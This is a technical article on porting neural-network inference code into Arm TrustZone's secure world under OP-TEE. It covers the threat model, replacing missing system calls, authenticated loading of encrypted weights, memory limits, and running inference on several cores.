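# Porting deep-learning inference code into a secure world

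## What is the secure world, and what does inference code expect that it lacks?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to run code that a device's main operating system cannot read or alter. On phones and embedded boards with Arm processors, the usual TEE is TrustZone, which divides the system into a normal world that runs Android or Linux and a much smaller secure world. Device makers have mostly used the secure world for short, sensitive jobs such as managing keys or checking a fingerprint.

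Inference, which means running a trained neural network, is a newer use of the secure world. Doing it there can keep the network's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, away from whoever controls the phone. But programmers write inference code for Linux, and the secure world provides very few of the services that Linux does. Porting the code means rebuilding those services or doing without them.

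### Why hide a model from the phone that runs it?

A company that ships a model inside an app gives a copy to every customer. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, describes two common ways to take that copy. An attacker can find the model file in the app, where it is usually stored in a standard format, or dump the device's memory while the model runs. Encrypting the file stops only the first attack, because the app has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them, and the operating system's kernel can read all ordinary memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study which found that most mobile apps left their models unprotected and the rest only encrypted the file.

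The attacker who controls the kernel may be the phone's owner. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) assumes a user who controls the operating system and can read all of the device's memory and storage. Malware could also plausibly compromise the kernel, since the Linux kernel beneath Android has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities, according to *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

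These papers largely share a threat model. The attacker has kernel privileges, and so can read or change any normal-world memory, program peripherals to copy memory, and tamper with anything Linux returns to the secure world. The defender trusts the hardware and trusts secure boot (a chain of signature checks at start-up) to have loaded genuine secure-world software. Side channels such as timing are out of scope. Physical attacks on the memory chips are also out of scope, because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption.

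Wu and colleagues promise stronger protection for the model's weights than for the user's data. They also want to protect prompts, chat history and screen content, but they concede that an attacker can still steal an ordinary app's input and output, since both pass through the normal world.

### How TrustZone divides a device

Each processor core switches between a Secure and a Non-secure state. Arm also ranks software by privilege. Applications run at exception level 0 (EL0), operating-system kernels at EL1, hypervisors at EL2, and a small piece of firmware called the secure monitor at EL3. Each world has its own EL0 and EL1, and every change of state must pass through the monitor.

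Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021) describes how a core switches worlds. A kernel executes a secure monitor call (SMC) instruction, which raises an exception and moves the core to EL3. The monitor saves the registers of the world it is leaving, flips one bit in a control register, restores the other world's registers and returns into that world's kernel. Software has to save and restore the registers because the core has only one copy of its general-purpose and vector registers. Applications cannot execute the SMC instruction, so they must use a kernel driver.

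The weights sit in memory chips that other parts of the device can also reach, so a processor mode alone would not keep them secret. TrustZone therefore labels every access on the memory bus as Secure or Non-secure, and hardware along the path enforces the label. For main memory, the TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC) does this by marking off a few physically contiguous regions as secure. Arm's own controller, the TZC-400, supports up to nine regions. Only secure software can program the TZASC. It also checks devices that read memory directly, so an attacker cannot use a normal-world peripheral to fetch secure data. The TrustZone Protection Controller blocks the normal world from the control registers of any device assigned to the secure world.

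The barrier works in one direction. Secure software can reach the memory of both worlds, and normal-world software can reach only its own.

Existing phones divide resources between the secure and normal worlds once, at boot, and give the secure world a modest amount of memory and a few security-related devices. Some boards cannot make this division at all. VanNostrand and colleagues note that the Raspberry Pi 3, which OP-TEE officially supports, lacks a TZASC. The board can run secure-world code for experiments, but it gives a model no real protection.

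### How an app reaches code in the secure world

Inside the secure world a small trusted OS runs at EL1. OP-TEE, an open-source one, is the usual choice in research. On top of it, at EL0, run trusted applications (TAs), each of which acts as a service for a client application in the normal world. GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, defines the calls on both sides, and OP-TEE's *GlobalPlatform API* lists them in order:

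1. The client initialises a context, a connection to the TEE as a whole.
2. It opens a session with one trusted application, which it identifies by a unique number.
3. It invokes commands, each with its own command number, as many times as it likes.
4. It closes the session and then the context.

The client's library passes each request to a Linux driver, which issues the SMC. The trusted application's program file is usually stored on the Linux file system. A normal-world helper process named tee-supplicant fetches it, and OP-TEE checks its signature before running it. A user can therefore delete the file, but OP-TEE won't run an edited copy.

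Pictures, prompts and answers pass between the two worlds through shared memory. Both worlds need access to these buffers, so they are in normal memory, where the normal-world kernel can read or rewrite them at any moment, and any secrets in them need encryption. Arm stresses that secure-world code has to assume that any request or data from the normal world may be malicious. A careful trusted application first copies a request into secure memory, then checks the copy.

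The trusted OS does not control when it runs. According to OP-TEE's *Core*, OP-TEE has no thread scheduler. It assigns a trusted thread to each Linux thread that calls in, and the trusted thread runs only when Linux schedules its caller. A hostile kernel can therefore starve a trusted application. Designers accept this and leave denial of service out of the threat model because starving the application reveals nothing.

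### One inference run, step by step

A Linux program that labels photos or answers prompts begins by opening its weight file and mapping it into memory, and Linux then reads pages from flash storage as the program touches them. A trusted application has no equivalent, and *UIEE* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application's C library lacks ordinary file operations. The storage interface that GlobalPlatform defines is for the application's own data and keys. To read a normal file, OP-TEE suspends the trusted thread and sends a request to Linux, where tee-supplicant reads the file and returns the bytes through shared memory. Because the file passes through Linux, the model's owner has to encrypt it beforehand, and the trusted application has to decrypt it piece by piece into secure memory.

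That outward request also allows an Iago attack, in which an untrusted operating system returns false results to trusted code that requested a service. Linux might supply an outdated weight file, or report a length larger than the buffer meant to hold the data. Ordinary inference code reasonably trusts its kernel and would accept either reply. Ported code has to treat every reply as hostile input, including the time of day, which OP-TEE can fetch from the normal world. Wang and colleagues worry about a subtler version, where the attacker tampers with the exchange between the worlds so that the inference framework itself leaks the weights.

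Next the program allocates buffers for weights and intermediate results. On Linux it can normally get gigabytes. The example configuration in OP-TEE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives OP-TEE 32 MB in total, which leaves 30 MB for all trusted applications together, and a typical application gets a 2 KB stack and 32 KB of data. Developers can raise these figures, within the memory that the board sets aside. VanNostrand and colleagues found that OP-TEE in 2019 limited each trusted application to roughly 7 MB, while MobileNet-v2, an image network designed for phones, needed 630 MB. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, take 7.5 GB at 8 bits each.

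Inference code then starts worker threads, typically several, to spread the multiplication over the cores. A trusted application cannot create a thread. OP-TEE has no counterpart to pthreads, the standard threading interface on Linux, and its documentation recommends running two or more trusted applications at once and having them talk to each other.

Inference code also calls a maths library, and much of this software is C++. OP-TEE does not support C++ libraries; its developers consider support possible but laborious and have no plans to add it. The programming interface for trusted applications mainly covers storage, cryptography, time and arithmetic, but the arithmetic functions are for the very large integers used in cryptography and do not help with matrices. The processor's vector instructions do work in the secure world, so a programmer who supplies plain C routines can still make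 them fast.

Finally, on a recent phone, the program runs its heaviest computations on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip block specialised for neural-network arithmetic. It does this through a driver in the Linux kernel, which programs the NPU and tells it where in memory to find the data. Phones configure the NPU as a normal-world device at boot because ordinary apps need it for tasks such as photo editing. The driver also runs in the normal world, and the TZASC stops the NPU from reading secure memory. Without a workaround, a trusted application can use only the CPU for inference.

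VanNostrand and colleagues wrote in 2019 that code in a TEE has neither the usual system calls nor dynamic threading, and that memory is short, so "the inference code, and perhaps the models as well, must be heavily modified". The models may need changing because a network that does not fit in memory has to run in pieces, and some ways of dividing it change its structure.

They also write that operations in a TEE typically run orders of magnitude slower than outside. For TrustZone, this is misleading if read as a claim about arithmetic, because the same cores execute both worlds. The slowdown comes from decryption, world switches, running on a single thread and having no NPU. Yan and colleagues give some evidence for this. They supplied the missing services and ran eight unmodified Linux applications, including machine learning, in isolated secure memory with negligible slowdown on a board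 with one core enabled. Yan and colleagues' list of what a stock trusted OS lacks is still much the same as the 2019 list.

### Why the trusted OS stays so bare

The trusted OS leaves these features out to keep the trusted computing base (TCB) minimal. The TCB is all the code that must be correct for the protection to hold, and engineers usually measure it in lines. Every service in the trusted OS adds lines, and some of those lines will have bugs. Yan and colleagues describe the short list of operations and the single-threaded design as deliberate choices made for this reason.

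The secure world's software is small compared with Linux but much larger than the smallest kernels. Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues, in *SoK*, a study of TrustZone security, counted 110,000 lines in OP-TEE's kernel and another 100,000 in the monitor firmware. Linux had 15 million, and seL4, a kernel whose correctness its developers have formally proved, had 19,000. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (2024) gives a more recent count of 192,114 lines for the firmware and 242,849 for the trusted OS. The two counts may not cover the same components, so they are weak evidence of growth, but both put more than 200,000 lines in the secure world before anyone adds a neural network. Wang and colleagues estimate that the Linux driver for a single NPU, with the kernel code it depends on, would add more than 60,000.

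Cerdeira and colleagues found 124 published vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems between 2013 and 2018, of which 53 (43%) were rated critical. Linux had 1,647 over the same period, of which 242 (15%) were critical. Qualcomm's system accounts for 92 of the 124, but they warn that this may reflect diligent reporting more than poor code.

For anyone porting inference code, the kind of bug matters more than the number. Cerdeira and colleagues sorted 187 reports of implementation errors. In 62 of them, the largest group, a trusted application failed to check its inputs properly, and in another 52 the trusted kernel did the same. Inference code has many places where this mistake can occur, because it parses a complicated file from the attacker's side of the barrier and takes array sizes from it.

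A flaw in one trusted application can also compromise the rest of the device. The security researcher Gal Beniamini showed that an unprivileged Android app could take over Widevine, a trusted application for copy-protected video on Qualcomm phones, and then the trusted kernel. Qualcomm's system also let any trusted application map normal-world memory, so control of Widevine was enough to take over Linux. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) describes the isolation between secure-world applications as rather weak, with an attack surface that grows as vendors add more of them. A vulnerability in a ported inference framework could therefore let an attacker take over the whole phone, including any keys that other trusted applications hold. Device makers have good reason to be wary of letting app developers put large programs in the secure world.

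An Intel SGX enclave protects part of one ordinary process and has less power over the rest of the machine than TrustZone's secure world. According to *Enclave-Aware Compartmentalization and Secure Sharing with Sirius* (2020), SGX directly supports attestation (proof to an outsider of which code is running), while TrustZone does not. A confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX, AMD SEV or Arm CCA, protects an entire guest operating system, so inference code keeps its system calls and threads, but the TCB is much larger. Most embedded boards in use lack the Armv9 hardware that CCA requires.

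## How is inference code rewritten to run without the usual system calls and libraries?

On a TrustZone device, programmers usually port the code by hand. They take a small inference library, find every point where it relies on Linux, and write a replacement for each. The amount of work depends on what the trusted OS already supplies.

### What a trusted application can call

GlobalPlatform's *TEE Internal Core API Specification* (2021) defines the standard interface. Its C functions fall into six families: storage, cryptography, time, big-number arithmetic, peripheral access, and a core framework for memory allocation and communication with clients. The interface has no functions for opening ordinary files or multiplying matrices.

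A trusted application also has five entry points in place of a Linux program's main function. The trusted OS calls one of them when it creates or destroys the application, when a client opens or closes a session, and when a command arrives. A command carries a number and four parameters, and each parameter holds either two 32-bit integers or a reference to a shared buffer. A program that takes a file name and prints a label therefore has to become a set of commands, such as one that loads a layer and one that classifies a picture.

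Programming mistakes also have harsher consequences. If an application passes an invalid handle to the interface, the trusted OS raises a panic, which the application cannot catch. The panic kills that instance of the application, frees its memory and closes every client's session. GlobalPlatform prefers this to returning an error code because careless handling of error codes often creates vulnerabilities. In an inference service, a panic discards the loaded model, so the client has to send all the weights again.

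OP-TEE adds its own partial C standard library, with functions such as `malloc`, `memcpy`, `snprintf` and `qsort`, according to its *Libraries* documentation. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026) overstate the gap in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* when they write that OP-TEE has no C standard library. The documentation advises developers to call GlobalPlatform's equivalents, such as `TEE_Malloc`, so that their code will also run on other trusted OSes. But many trusted applications mix GlobalPlatform functions, C library functions and calls specific to one vendor's TEE, as *TÄMU* (2026) notes. To port such an application between two TEEs that support the first two kinds, a developer needs to change only the vendor-specific calls.

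Much of what inference code uses is still missing, including the standard maths library. *Porting libraries to TrustZone*, a guide for programmers, lists the POSIX calls `open`, `read`, `write` and `mmap` as missing, along with `printf`. OP-TEE has an extension called `mmap`, but it supplies empty memory and does not map a file from flash. Vandenberghe and colleagues add that this memory comes from outside the application's allotment, so a large request leaves less for every other trusted application.

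These gaps affect nearly every part of an inference framework. The loader opens a configuration file and a weight file, error handling prints to the console, and layers call `exp` to turn scores into probabilities and `sqrt` to normalise them. A C++ framework also needs containers and exceptions from a standard library that OP-TEE does not support. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* reports 1.7 million lines of C++ in TensorFlow and 776,000 in PyTorch. Darknet, with about 20,000 lines of C and 604 of C++, is a natural starting point for a port. Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2020) used it for *DarkneTZ*, which places only some of a network's layers in the secure world.

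Porting to Intel SGX is easier because others have already rebuilt the C library for it. *secureTF* (2021) describes a port of all of TensorFlow using SCONE, a system that supplies a modified C library for running existing programs in SGX. Even so, the developers had to recompile some dependencies against that library or turn off TensorFlow's backtrace feature, which relied on the usual Linux C library. For OP-TEE, Apache's Teaclave TrustZone SDK gives programmers Rust's standard library and many third-party packages, but a framework written in C or C++ would have to be rewritten in Rust to use them.

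### Compile, collect the missing symbols, replace them

*Porting libraries to TrustZone* uses build errors to find what the programmer must supply. The programmer compiles the library as a trusted application, and the build fails with a list of undefined symbols, the functions and variables that the code uses but the secure world lacks. For each one, the programmer writes a function with the same name, arguments and return type, and links it in. The inference code can stay mostly unchanged.

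Some replacement functions can be empty. *How we ported a vision library (SOD) to TEE* describes a port of SOD, a C library for image processing and small neural networks. OP-TEE lacked `fputs` and `fwrite`, so the port supplies empty versions of them, and of file functions that the code does not need but must link against. An empty function is safe only if nothing depends on its result. An empty `fwrite` that discards log messages is harmless, but an empty `read` that returns success would leave a layer full of zeros.

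Other functions have to work. One option is to emulate them, which means writing new code inside the secure world that gives the same result. The new code has to cover only the cases that the program uses. Suppose profiling in the normal world shows that a program calls `pow(a, n)`, which raises a number to a power, only to compute squares. The guide's replacement rejects every other exponent. With the floating-point types that C programs expect, it looks like this:

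```c
double pow(double a, double n)
{
    if (n != 2.0)
        TEE_Panic(TEE_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED);
    return a * a;
}
```

The check in the first line of the body stops the application at the first unsupported call. Without it, a new model that needed a cube would silently get a square, and the error would be easy to miss because a network with slightly wrong arithmetic still produces plausible labels. The programmer has to repeat the profiling for each new model because the exponents one network uses are weak evidence of which ones another will use.

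For the rest of the maths, the SOD port uses a compiled library copied from a Linux system image for the same processor type. Its developers made small changes to two header files and linked the library to the trusted application. This can work because functions such as `sin` compute on registers and rarely need the kernel. However, it adds a binary to the trusted computing base without anyone reading its source as part of the port.

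With these replacements, SOD's image functions, including edge detection and greyscale image loading, ran in the secure world. Its neural networks did not, because they needed about 80 MB of memory, more than the secure world had.

### Reading an encrypted weight file through Linux

Emulating a function that needs flash storage takes much more code, because the secure world would need a file system and a flash driver. The alternative is to outsource the call to the normal world, which does the work and returns the result as bytes. OP-TEE already loads trusted applications this way, and OP-TEE's *Trusted Applications* documents the checks it makes, which also suit a weight file.

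Before the device ships, the model's owner splits the weight file into chunks, perhaps one per layer, and encrypts each with AES-GCM. This cipher mode also produces an authentication tag, a short value that only someone with the key can compute correctly. The tag can cover unencrypted data too, so the owner uses it to cover the chunk's number and the model's version as well. Vandenberghe and colleagues derive the decryption key from a secret that the model's distributor burns into the chip's fuses, where only the secure world can read it.

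When the application needs a layer, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The trusted application requests a file, an offset and a length. It has to send this unencrypted, so the Linux kernel learns which part of the model the application is loading.
2. A normal-world process reads the bytes into shared memory.
3. The trusted application copies exactly the number of bytes it requested into secure memory. It does not use a length supplied by Linux to size the copy, and it never reads the shared buffer again, because the kernel could change the contents after a check.
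4. It computes the tag over its private copy, with the chunk number and version that it expects. If the result does not match, it wipes the copy and stops.
5. Only then does it give the decrypted weights to the layer code.

Checking the tag detects altered bytes and genuine chunks from the wrong layer. To detect an old but genuine file, the application must also know which version is current. OP-TEE keeps a record of the current version for trusted applications in its secure storage, but the protection works only if the record is in a replay-protected flash partition. Otherwise, Linux could restore the old record along with the old file.

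The tag matters even to an owner who cares only about secrecy. Vandenberghe and colleagues point out that without it, an attacker could flip bits in the encrypted weights, run the model, and possibly recover the weights from how its outputs change.

The encrypted storage that GlobalPlatform defines is poorly suited to the weights because OP-TEE designed it for objects of a few kilobytes. GlobalPlatform also ties the stored data to one device, while a company usually wants to ship the same file to every customer.

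Outsourcing works best for simple calls. A file read returns plain bytes, which the owner can authenticate in advance. `stat`, which describes a file, returns a structure that the trusted side has to rebuild field by field. The owner cannot authenticate live answers in advance, such as the amount of free disk space, so a port should not base any security decision on them. *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone* (2019) advises developers to remove as many system calls as they can before they start porting. Some systems forward every system call automatically, and library OSes handle most of them inside the TEE, but a hand port replaces only the few that the model needs.

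### A complete port for a small board

*Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* applies this approach to whole image networks. Xie, Wang and colleagues started from Darknet and divided the work between the normal and secure worlds. They call the library Tinylib and the memory scheme around it Smart-Zone.

N-Tinylib, the part that stays in Linux, has 18,694 lines of code. It reads the network's configuration file, loads the encrypted weights and resizes the input image. S-Tinylib, with 2,538 lines, runs in the secure world and contains the network's layers, including convolution, pooling, normalisation and activation functions. A third part, Tinylibm, supplies `sqrt`, `exp`, `floor`, `sin` and the few other maths functions that the layers call. It has 827 lines, compared with 5,203 in Fdlibm, the library it is modelled on.

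The secure world therefore gains 3,365 lines, which adds about 1.4% to OP-TEE. The addition is this small because all the file handling stays outside the secure world, but this exposes some information. Normal-world code parses the configuration file and N-Tinylib prepares the picture, so an attacker who controls Linux learns the network's architecture and sees the picture, though the weights stay hidden.

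#### Making room for the model

Xie and colleagues tested three networks that are small by current standards. ResNet-18 needs 144.5 MB of memory, Darknet Reference 93.59 MB and MobileNet 133.1 MB, but OP-TEE offered about 16 MB. They calculated each requirement by adding up the memory for the weights, the layer outputs and the trusted OS itself. At build time, they then raised the limits on the number of page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, and on the size of the physical region that TrustZone marks as secure. Each page table covers 2 MB, so ResNet-18 requires 73.

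Weights enter through shared memory, and a larger buffer means fewer trips. For ResNet-18 the team measured loading times and fitted the curve

y = 179.42 × x^(−0.82)

where y is the transfer time in seconds and x is the buffer size in 4 KB pages. They stop enlarging the buffer when one more page would save only about a hundredth of a second. That point comes at 776 KB, with a transfer time of 2.387 seconds.

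Enlarging both regions can make the end of the shared region run into the start of the secure one. The memory-priority method keeps the secure region protected if this happens. The TZASC lets memory regions overlap and applies the rule of the region with the highest priority. Xie and colleagues define one region that covers all memory and is open to Linux, a second for shared memory, and a third, with the highest priority, for secure memory. If a misconfiguration makes the shared and secure regions overlap, the contested addresses stay secure. Linux loses part of its buffer, which a developer will notice, but the model does not leak.

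The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. VanNostrand and colleagues noted that the original Raspberry Pi 3 has no TZASC. If the 3B+ also lacks one, the experiments measure speed and code size but do not demonstrate the protection.

Large secure memory also slowed every call into the trusted application. OP-TEE 3.8.0 released and rebuilt the application's page tables at each command, which took 2 milliseconds with 16 MB of secure memory and 57 milliseconds with 500 MB. Xie and colleagues changed the trusted OS to build the tables when a session opens and keep them until it closes. A call then takes 0.14 milliseconds at any memory size. OP-TEE rebuilds the tables to avoid deadlock when several threads compete for them, but Xie and colleagues accept the change because a small device will usually run only one such application at a time. A product with several trusted applications could not rely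 on that. All of the changes to the trusted OS total 32 lines.

#### Where the speed came from

The main result is inference 3.13 times as fast as a baseline "in TEEs", with 66% less energy. The baseline is the same inference run entirely in the secure world without the team's optimisations. Compiling with GCC's `-Ofast` option, which lets the compiler use vector instructions more freely, made inference 2.54 times as fast by itself. Tinylibm brought the total to 3.13, mainly through a faster square root. The memory scheme lets the whole network fit and reduces the overhead of calls, but neither effect accounts for the speedup, although the abstract suggests otherwise by describing the baseline as a method without memory optimisation.

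`-Ofast` also lets the compiler break some rules of the language and of floating-point arithmetic. Xie and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their tests, but another port would have to test its own accuracy.

Deleting code saved much more time. When Darknet builds a network, it fills each layer with random numbers. Only training needs this step, because in inference the trained weights overwrite the numbers. With the slow maths functions available in the secure world, the step took 1,036 seconds for ResNet-18. Without it, building the network took 3.1 seconds. Training-only code like this is worth looking for first when porting a training framework.

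After these changes, processing a picture used only 7.5% more energy in the secure world than in Linux. Vandenberghe and colleagues found a similarly small overhead on a much faster board, where a suite of numerical loops in plain C ran 2.6% slower in OP-TEE than in Linux.

### What the line counts leave out

ResNet-18 still took 18.7 seconds per picture, which is slow even for a cheap board. The network needs roughly two billion multiply-and-add operations, so the processor spent about a dozen clock cycles on each, although its vector unit can finish several per cycle. Established inference libraries come closer to that limit by using matrix routines hand-tuned for each processor. Many of those routines are part of large C++ code bases that also depend on threads. S-Tinylib uses plain C loops and leaves optimization to the compiler. A team could port tuned routines one at a time, but each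 would add lines to the trusted code.

#### Operators

A small library supports only the operations that someone has written for it. Tinylib's converter turns a PyTorch model into the format of Caffe, an older framework, and then into Tinylib's own format. The converter has to translate each layer type. For example, it splits PyTorch's batch normalisation into two Caffe layers. If a new network uses an operation that S-Tinylib lacks, a converter cannot supply it, so somebody has to write the operation in C and test it in the secure world.

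The compiler onnx2c removes the need for an inference library by translating a model in ONNX, a common exchange format, into a C program for that one network. The program's buffers are fixed in advance, and it depends only on the standard maths functions. This suits a trusted application well, but Vandenberghe and colleagues report that onnx2c implements only half of ONNX's operators. Because the weights are part of the program, their MobileNetV2 application was 14.9 MiB, too large for OP-TEE to load. The weights also need encryption, because anyone with root access can read an unencrypted trusted application stored on the Linux file system. OP-TEE signs every trusted application but encrypts it only if the developer turns that on.

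#### Debugging

When a port crashes, the programmer has fewer debugging tools than on Linux. *Porting libraries to TrustZone* reports that trusted applications can't be debugged with gdb, the standard Linux debugger, and that most debugging consists of printing messages. However, OP-TEE supports gdb when the whole system runs in the QEMU emulator, and STMicroelectronics documents how to use it on its own hardware. The emulator helps with logic errors but doesn't reproduce a real board's timing or memory layout. OP-TEE's *Debugging techniques* also lists crash dumps, function tracing and profiling. Closed systems may offer even fewer tools. Qualcomm's documentation warns that the current release does not enable logs from its TEE.

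A raw crash dump from OP-TEE gives register values, memory regions and a column of addresses. In an example from the SOD port, the application crashed when it tried to access address 0x10. A script supplied with OP-TEE turned the addresses into names and showed that the fault was in `stbi__err`, a small routine that records why an image failed to load. OP-TEE's *Abort dumps / call stack* explains that the developer has to run the script on the build machine because it reads the trusted application's symbols. Diagnosing a crash on a customer's phone therefore requires getting the dump to someone who has the matching build.

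#### Signing and access

By default the build tools sign each trusted application with a test key, and OP-TEE ships the private half of that key with its source code. A product that keeps this key would accept a trusted application from anybody, including one written to attack other trusted applications. The device maker has to create its own key, keep the private half offline and build the public half into the trusted OS. An app developer who doesn't control the device needs the maker's cooperation, and OP-TEE supports this with subkeys that can sign only applications with certain identifiers. On Android the app also needs permission to reach the TEE driver, which the default security policy denies.

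#### Keeping the port alive

A port is a fork, a separate copy that gets fixes from the original only if someone merges them. nkicsl's *SmartZone*, the code repository for Tinylib, specifies OP-TEE 3.8.0 and Linux 4.14. Vandenberghe and colleagues had moved to OP-TEE 4.8 for their emulator tests in 2026. To move Tinylib to 4.8, someone would have to reapply the 32 changed lines to a trusted OS whose memory management may have changed, and test again that nothing leaks.

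Other projects have also become outdated. Vandenberghe and colleagues found that TREO, a tool for running C programs in OP-TEE with few changes, supports only OP-TEE 4.2, from April 2024. WaTZ, a 2022 system that runs portable WebAssembly programs in OP-TEE, supports a single evaluation board and relies on a runtime from 2021. Vandenberghe and colleagues had to adapt it to a newer runtime and a different board before they could build on it. Staying on an old version of OP-TEE also puts the model's secrecy at risk once that version stops receiving security fixes.

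## Why does a trusted application usually get one thread, and how can inference use several cores?

Tinylib took 18.7 seconds to classify one picture with ResNet-18, and all of the layer code ran on one core. The board that nkicsl lists for it has four cores, but Tinylib could not use the other three because OP-TEE does not let a trusted application create threads.

OP-TEE has a fixed pool of threads for the whole secure world. A developer can enlarge the pool, but GlobalPlatform still allows only one call at a time into each running copy of an application.

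### How a call from Linux gets a thread

OP-TEE distinguishes fast monitor calls from yielding ones. A fast call runs to completion with interrupts masked, so it suits very short jobs. Commands to trusted applications use yielding calls, which Linux can interrupt. OP-TEE's documentation describes the sequence:

1. A Linux thread makes the monitor call, and the core it is running on enters the secure world.
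2. OP-TEE takes a free trusted thread from its pool. This is a stack together with space for saved registers.
3. OP-TEE unmasks interrupts and runs the command.
4. If an interrupt meant for Linux arrives, OP-TEE saves the trusted thread's state and returns to Linux, which handles the interrupt.
5. When Linux next runs the calling thread, that thread makes another monitor call. OP-TEE finds the saved state, checks that the trusted thread was waiting for this kind of return, and continues.
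6. When the command finishes, OP-TEE returns the trusted thread to the pool.

Between steps 4 and 5, Linux can run other programs for any length of time. It can also move the caller to another core, so OP-TEE reloads the application's memory mapping each time the application resumes. Linux on Arm commonly sets its timer to interrupt 250 times a second, and at that rate an 18.7-second inference run would leave and re-enter the secure world about 4,700 times.

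The build setting `CFG_NUM_THREADS` fixes the size of the thread pool. Debian's copy of OP-TEE's *thread.c* declares an array of that length, although another build option replaces the constant with a variable. Each trusted thread needs its own kernel stack of about 8 KB, which is a lot when secure memory is very small. A larger pool lets more calls run at once on different cores, but only if they go to different applications or to separate copies of one application.

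### One call at a time into each application

GlobalPlatform calls a running copy of a trusted application an instance, and each instance has its own memory. The trusted OS must finish one entry-point call into an instance before it starts another. Other calls wait in a queue, and the maker of the trusted OS chooses their order. Because no two calls can access the instance's memory at once, the application needs no locks to keep that memory consistent. This suits an application that manages keys, where a race between threads could expose a secret and a second core would save almost no time.

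Sharing one loaded model between two apps is a worse tradeoff for a language model, because the second app may wait until the first has received its whole answer. A developer can shorten the wait by having each command generate one token, so that commands from the two apps can alternate.

Short commands also make inference easier to stop. A client can request cancellation at any time, but the request interrupts only a few functions, such as `TEE_Wait`. A matrix loop runs to the end unless the programmer adds a check for cancellation.

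### What happens to parallel matrix code

Inference libraries usually speed up a matrix multiplication by giving each thread some of the rows. Many do this with OpenMP, a set of compiler annotations:

```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (int row = 0; row < rows; row++)
    multiply_row(row);
```

When a programmer compiles the code without OpenMP support, the compiler ignores the OpenMP annotation and produces an ordinary loop, which still gives the right answer but runs on one core.

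Code that calls pthreads directly fails to link, because `pthread_create` does not exist in the secure world. The programmer can supply a replacement that runs the worker function immediately and returns when it finishes. This works if the workers are independent, but it hangs if a worker waits for another thread, as in a thread pool, where each worker sleeps until it gets a job. The simplest fix for a library that does this is to set its thread count to one, if it has that option.

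Because of this, some comparisons between the worlds understate the slowdown a user would see. Vandenberghe and colleagues measured a 2.6% slowdown for plain C loops, which use one core in either world, but an inference library on Linux would normally use several.

Amdahl's law gives an upper limit on what the extra cores could add. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel on *n* equal cores, and the rest cannot, the speedup is

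S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose that 95% of Tinylib's 18.7 seconds is matrix work that four cores could share equally. The speedup would be 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/4), or 3.48, and the picture would take 5.4 seconds. The table repeats the calculation for other fractions. The fractions are assumptions, not measurements of Tinylib.

| Work that can run in parallel | Speedup on four cores | Time per picture |
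|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.50 | 7.5 s |
| 90% | 3.08 | 6.1 s |
| 95% | 3.48 | 5.4 s |
| 99% | 3.88 | 4.8 s |

The formula ignores the cost of coordinating threads, and it assumes that all cores are equally fast, whereas phones usually combine fast and slow ones. If a program cuts each layer into four equal slices and one slice lands on a core half as fast as the others, three threads finish early and wait for the fourth. In the 95% case, the speedup falls from 3.48 to 1.90. Cutting the work into many small pieces, which threads take as they become free, avoids most of that loss.

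### Can several sessions or instances replace threads?

A client in Linux can create four threads and open a session from each. In OP-TEE, whether this helps depends on the trusted application's single-instance and multi-session properties.

If a single instance accepts several sessions, they share one copy of the weights. But their calls go into the same queue, so only one core works at a time. The sessions also share the instance's memory, so a bug could expose one app's prompts to another. If the developer turns multi-session off, opening a second session fails with a "busy" error.

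If the application is multi-instance, each session gets its own instance, and four instances can run in parallel on four cores. This works well for separate inputs, so four instances could classify pictures from four cameras at once, although each picture would still take as long as before.

Using four instances to speed up one picture or one answer is much harder, because the instances don't share memory. Four full copies of Llama 3.1 8B would need about 30 GB for weights, while commodity smartphones have at most 24 GB of memory, according to Wang and colleagues. The developer could instead give each instance a quarter of every layer's weights. Each would then compute a quarter of the layer's output, but all four would need the complete output before starting the next layer.

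The workers could pass data through TA2TA, the interface listed in OP-TEE's FAQ for calls between trusted applications. Under GlobalPlatform's rules, though, opening a session to a multi-instance application always creates a new instance, so one worker cannot call another that is already running. The developer would need a separate single-instance application to hold the layer outputs. A worker that finished early could not wait for the others inside a call to that application, because its call would block theirs. The workers would have to check repeatedly whether the data was ready, or return to the client after every layer.

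OP-TEE also has a fixed number of page tables. One application with a large model can use nearly all of them, which prevents applications on other cores from running until it releases some. Because of this copying and waiting, separate instances are a poor substitute for threads for speeding up a single inference.

### Shadow threads in TZ-LLM

TZ-LLM, the system that Wang and colleagues built to run language models in TrustZone, lets one trusted application have several threads that share its memory. It leaves the choice of when and where they run to Linux. For every secure thread there is a shadow thread, an ordinary Linux thread in the client application whose job is to carry the secure thread onto a core. It works as follows:

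1. The trusted application creates a worker thread. The trusted OS holds the thread's context, meaning its saved registers and the point it has reached.
2. The system pairs the worker with a shadow thread in the client application.
3. The Linux scheduler chooses a core and runs the shadow thread there, as it would any other thread.
4. The shadow thread makes a monitor call. That core enters the secure world, and the trusted OS starts the paired worker or resumes it from its saved context.
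5. Linux runs other shadow threads on other cores, and each brings its own worker into the secure world. Several cores can now work on the same matrix, using one copy of the weights.

Wang and colleagues do not explain what happens when an interrupt arrives. Much like OP-TEE, the trusted OS presumably saves the worker's context in secure memory, returns to Linux, and waits for the shadow thread to call again.

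This design reuses Linux's scheduler, which already balances load across cores, so the trusted computing base doesn't need its own. Linux can also count the secure work toward the client's processor use and share the cores fairly with other apps. If the secure world took cores for itself, Linux would lose them without being able to adjust its scheduling in advance. Yan and colleagues' UIEE, which runs unmodified programs, uses thread migration instead.

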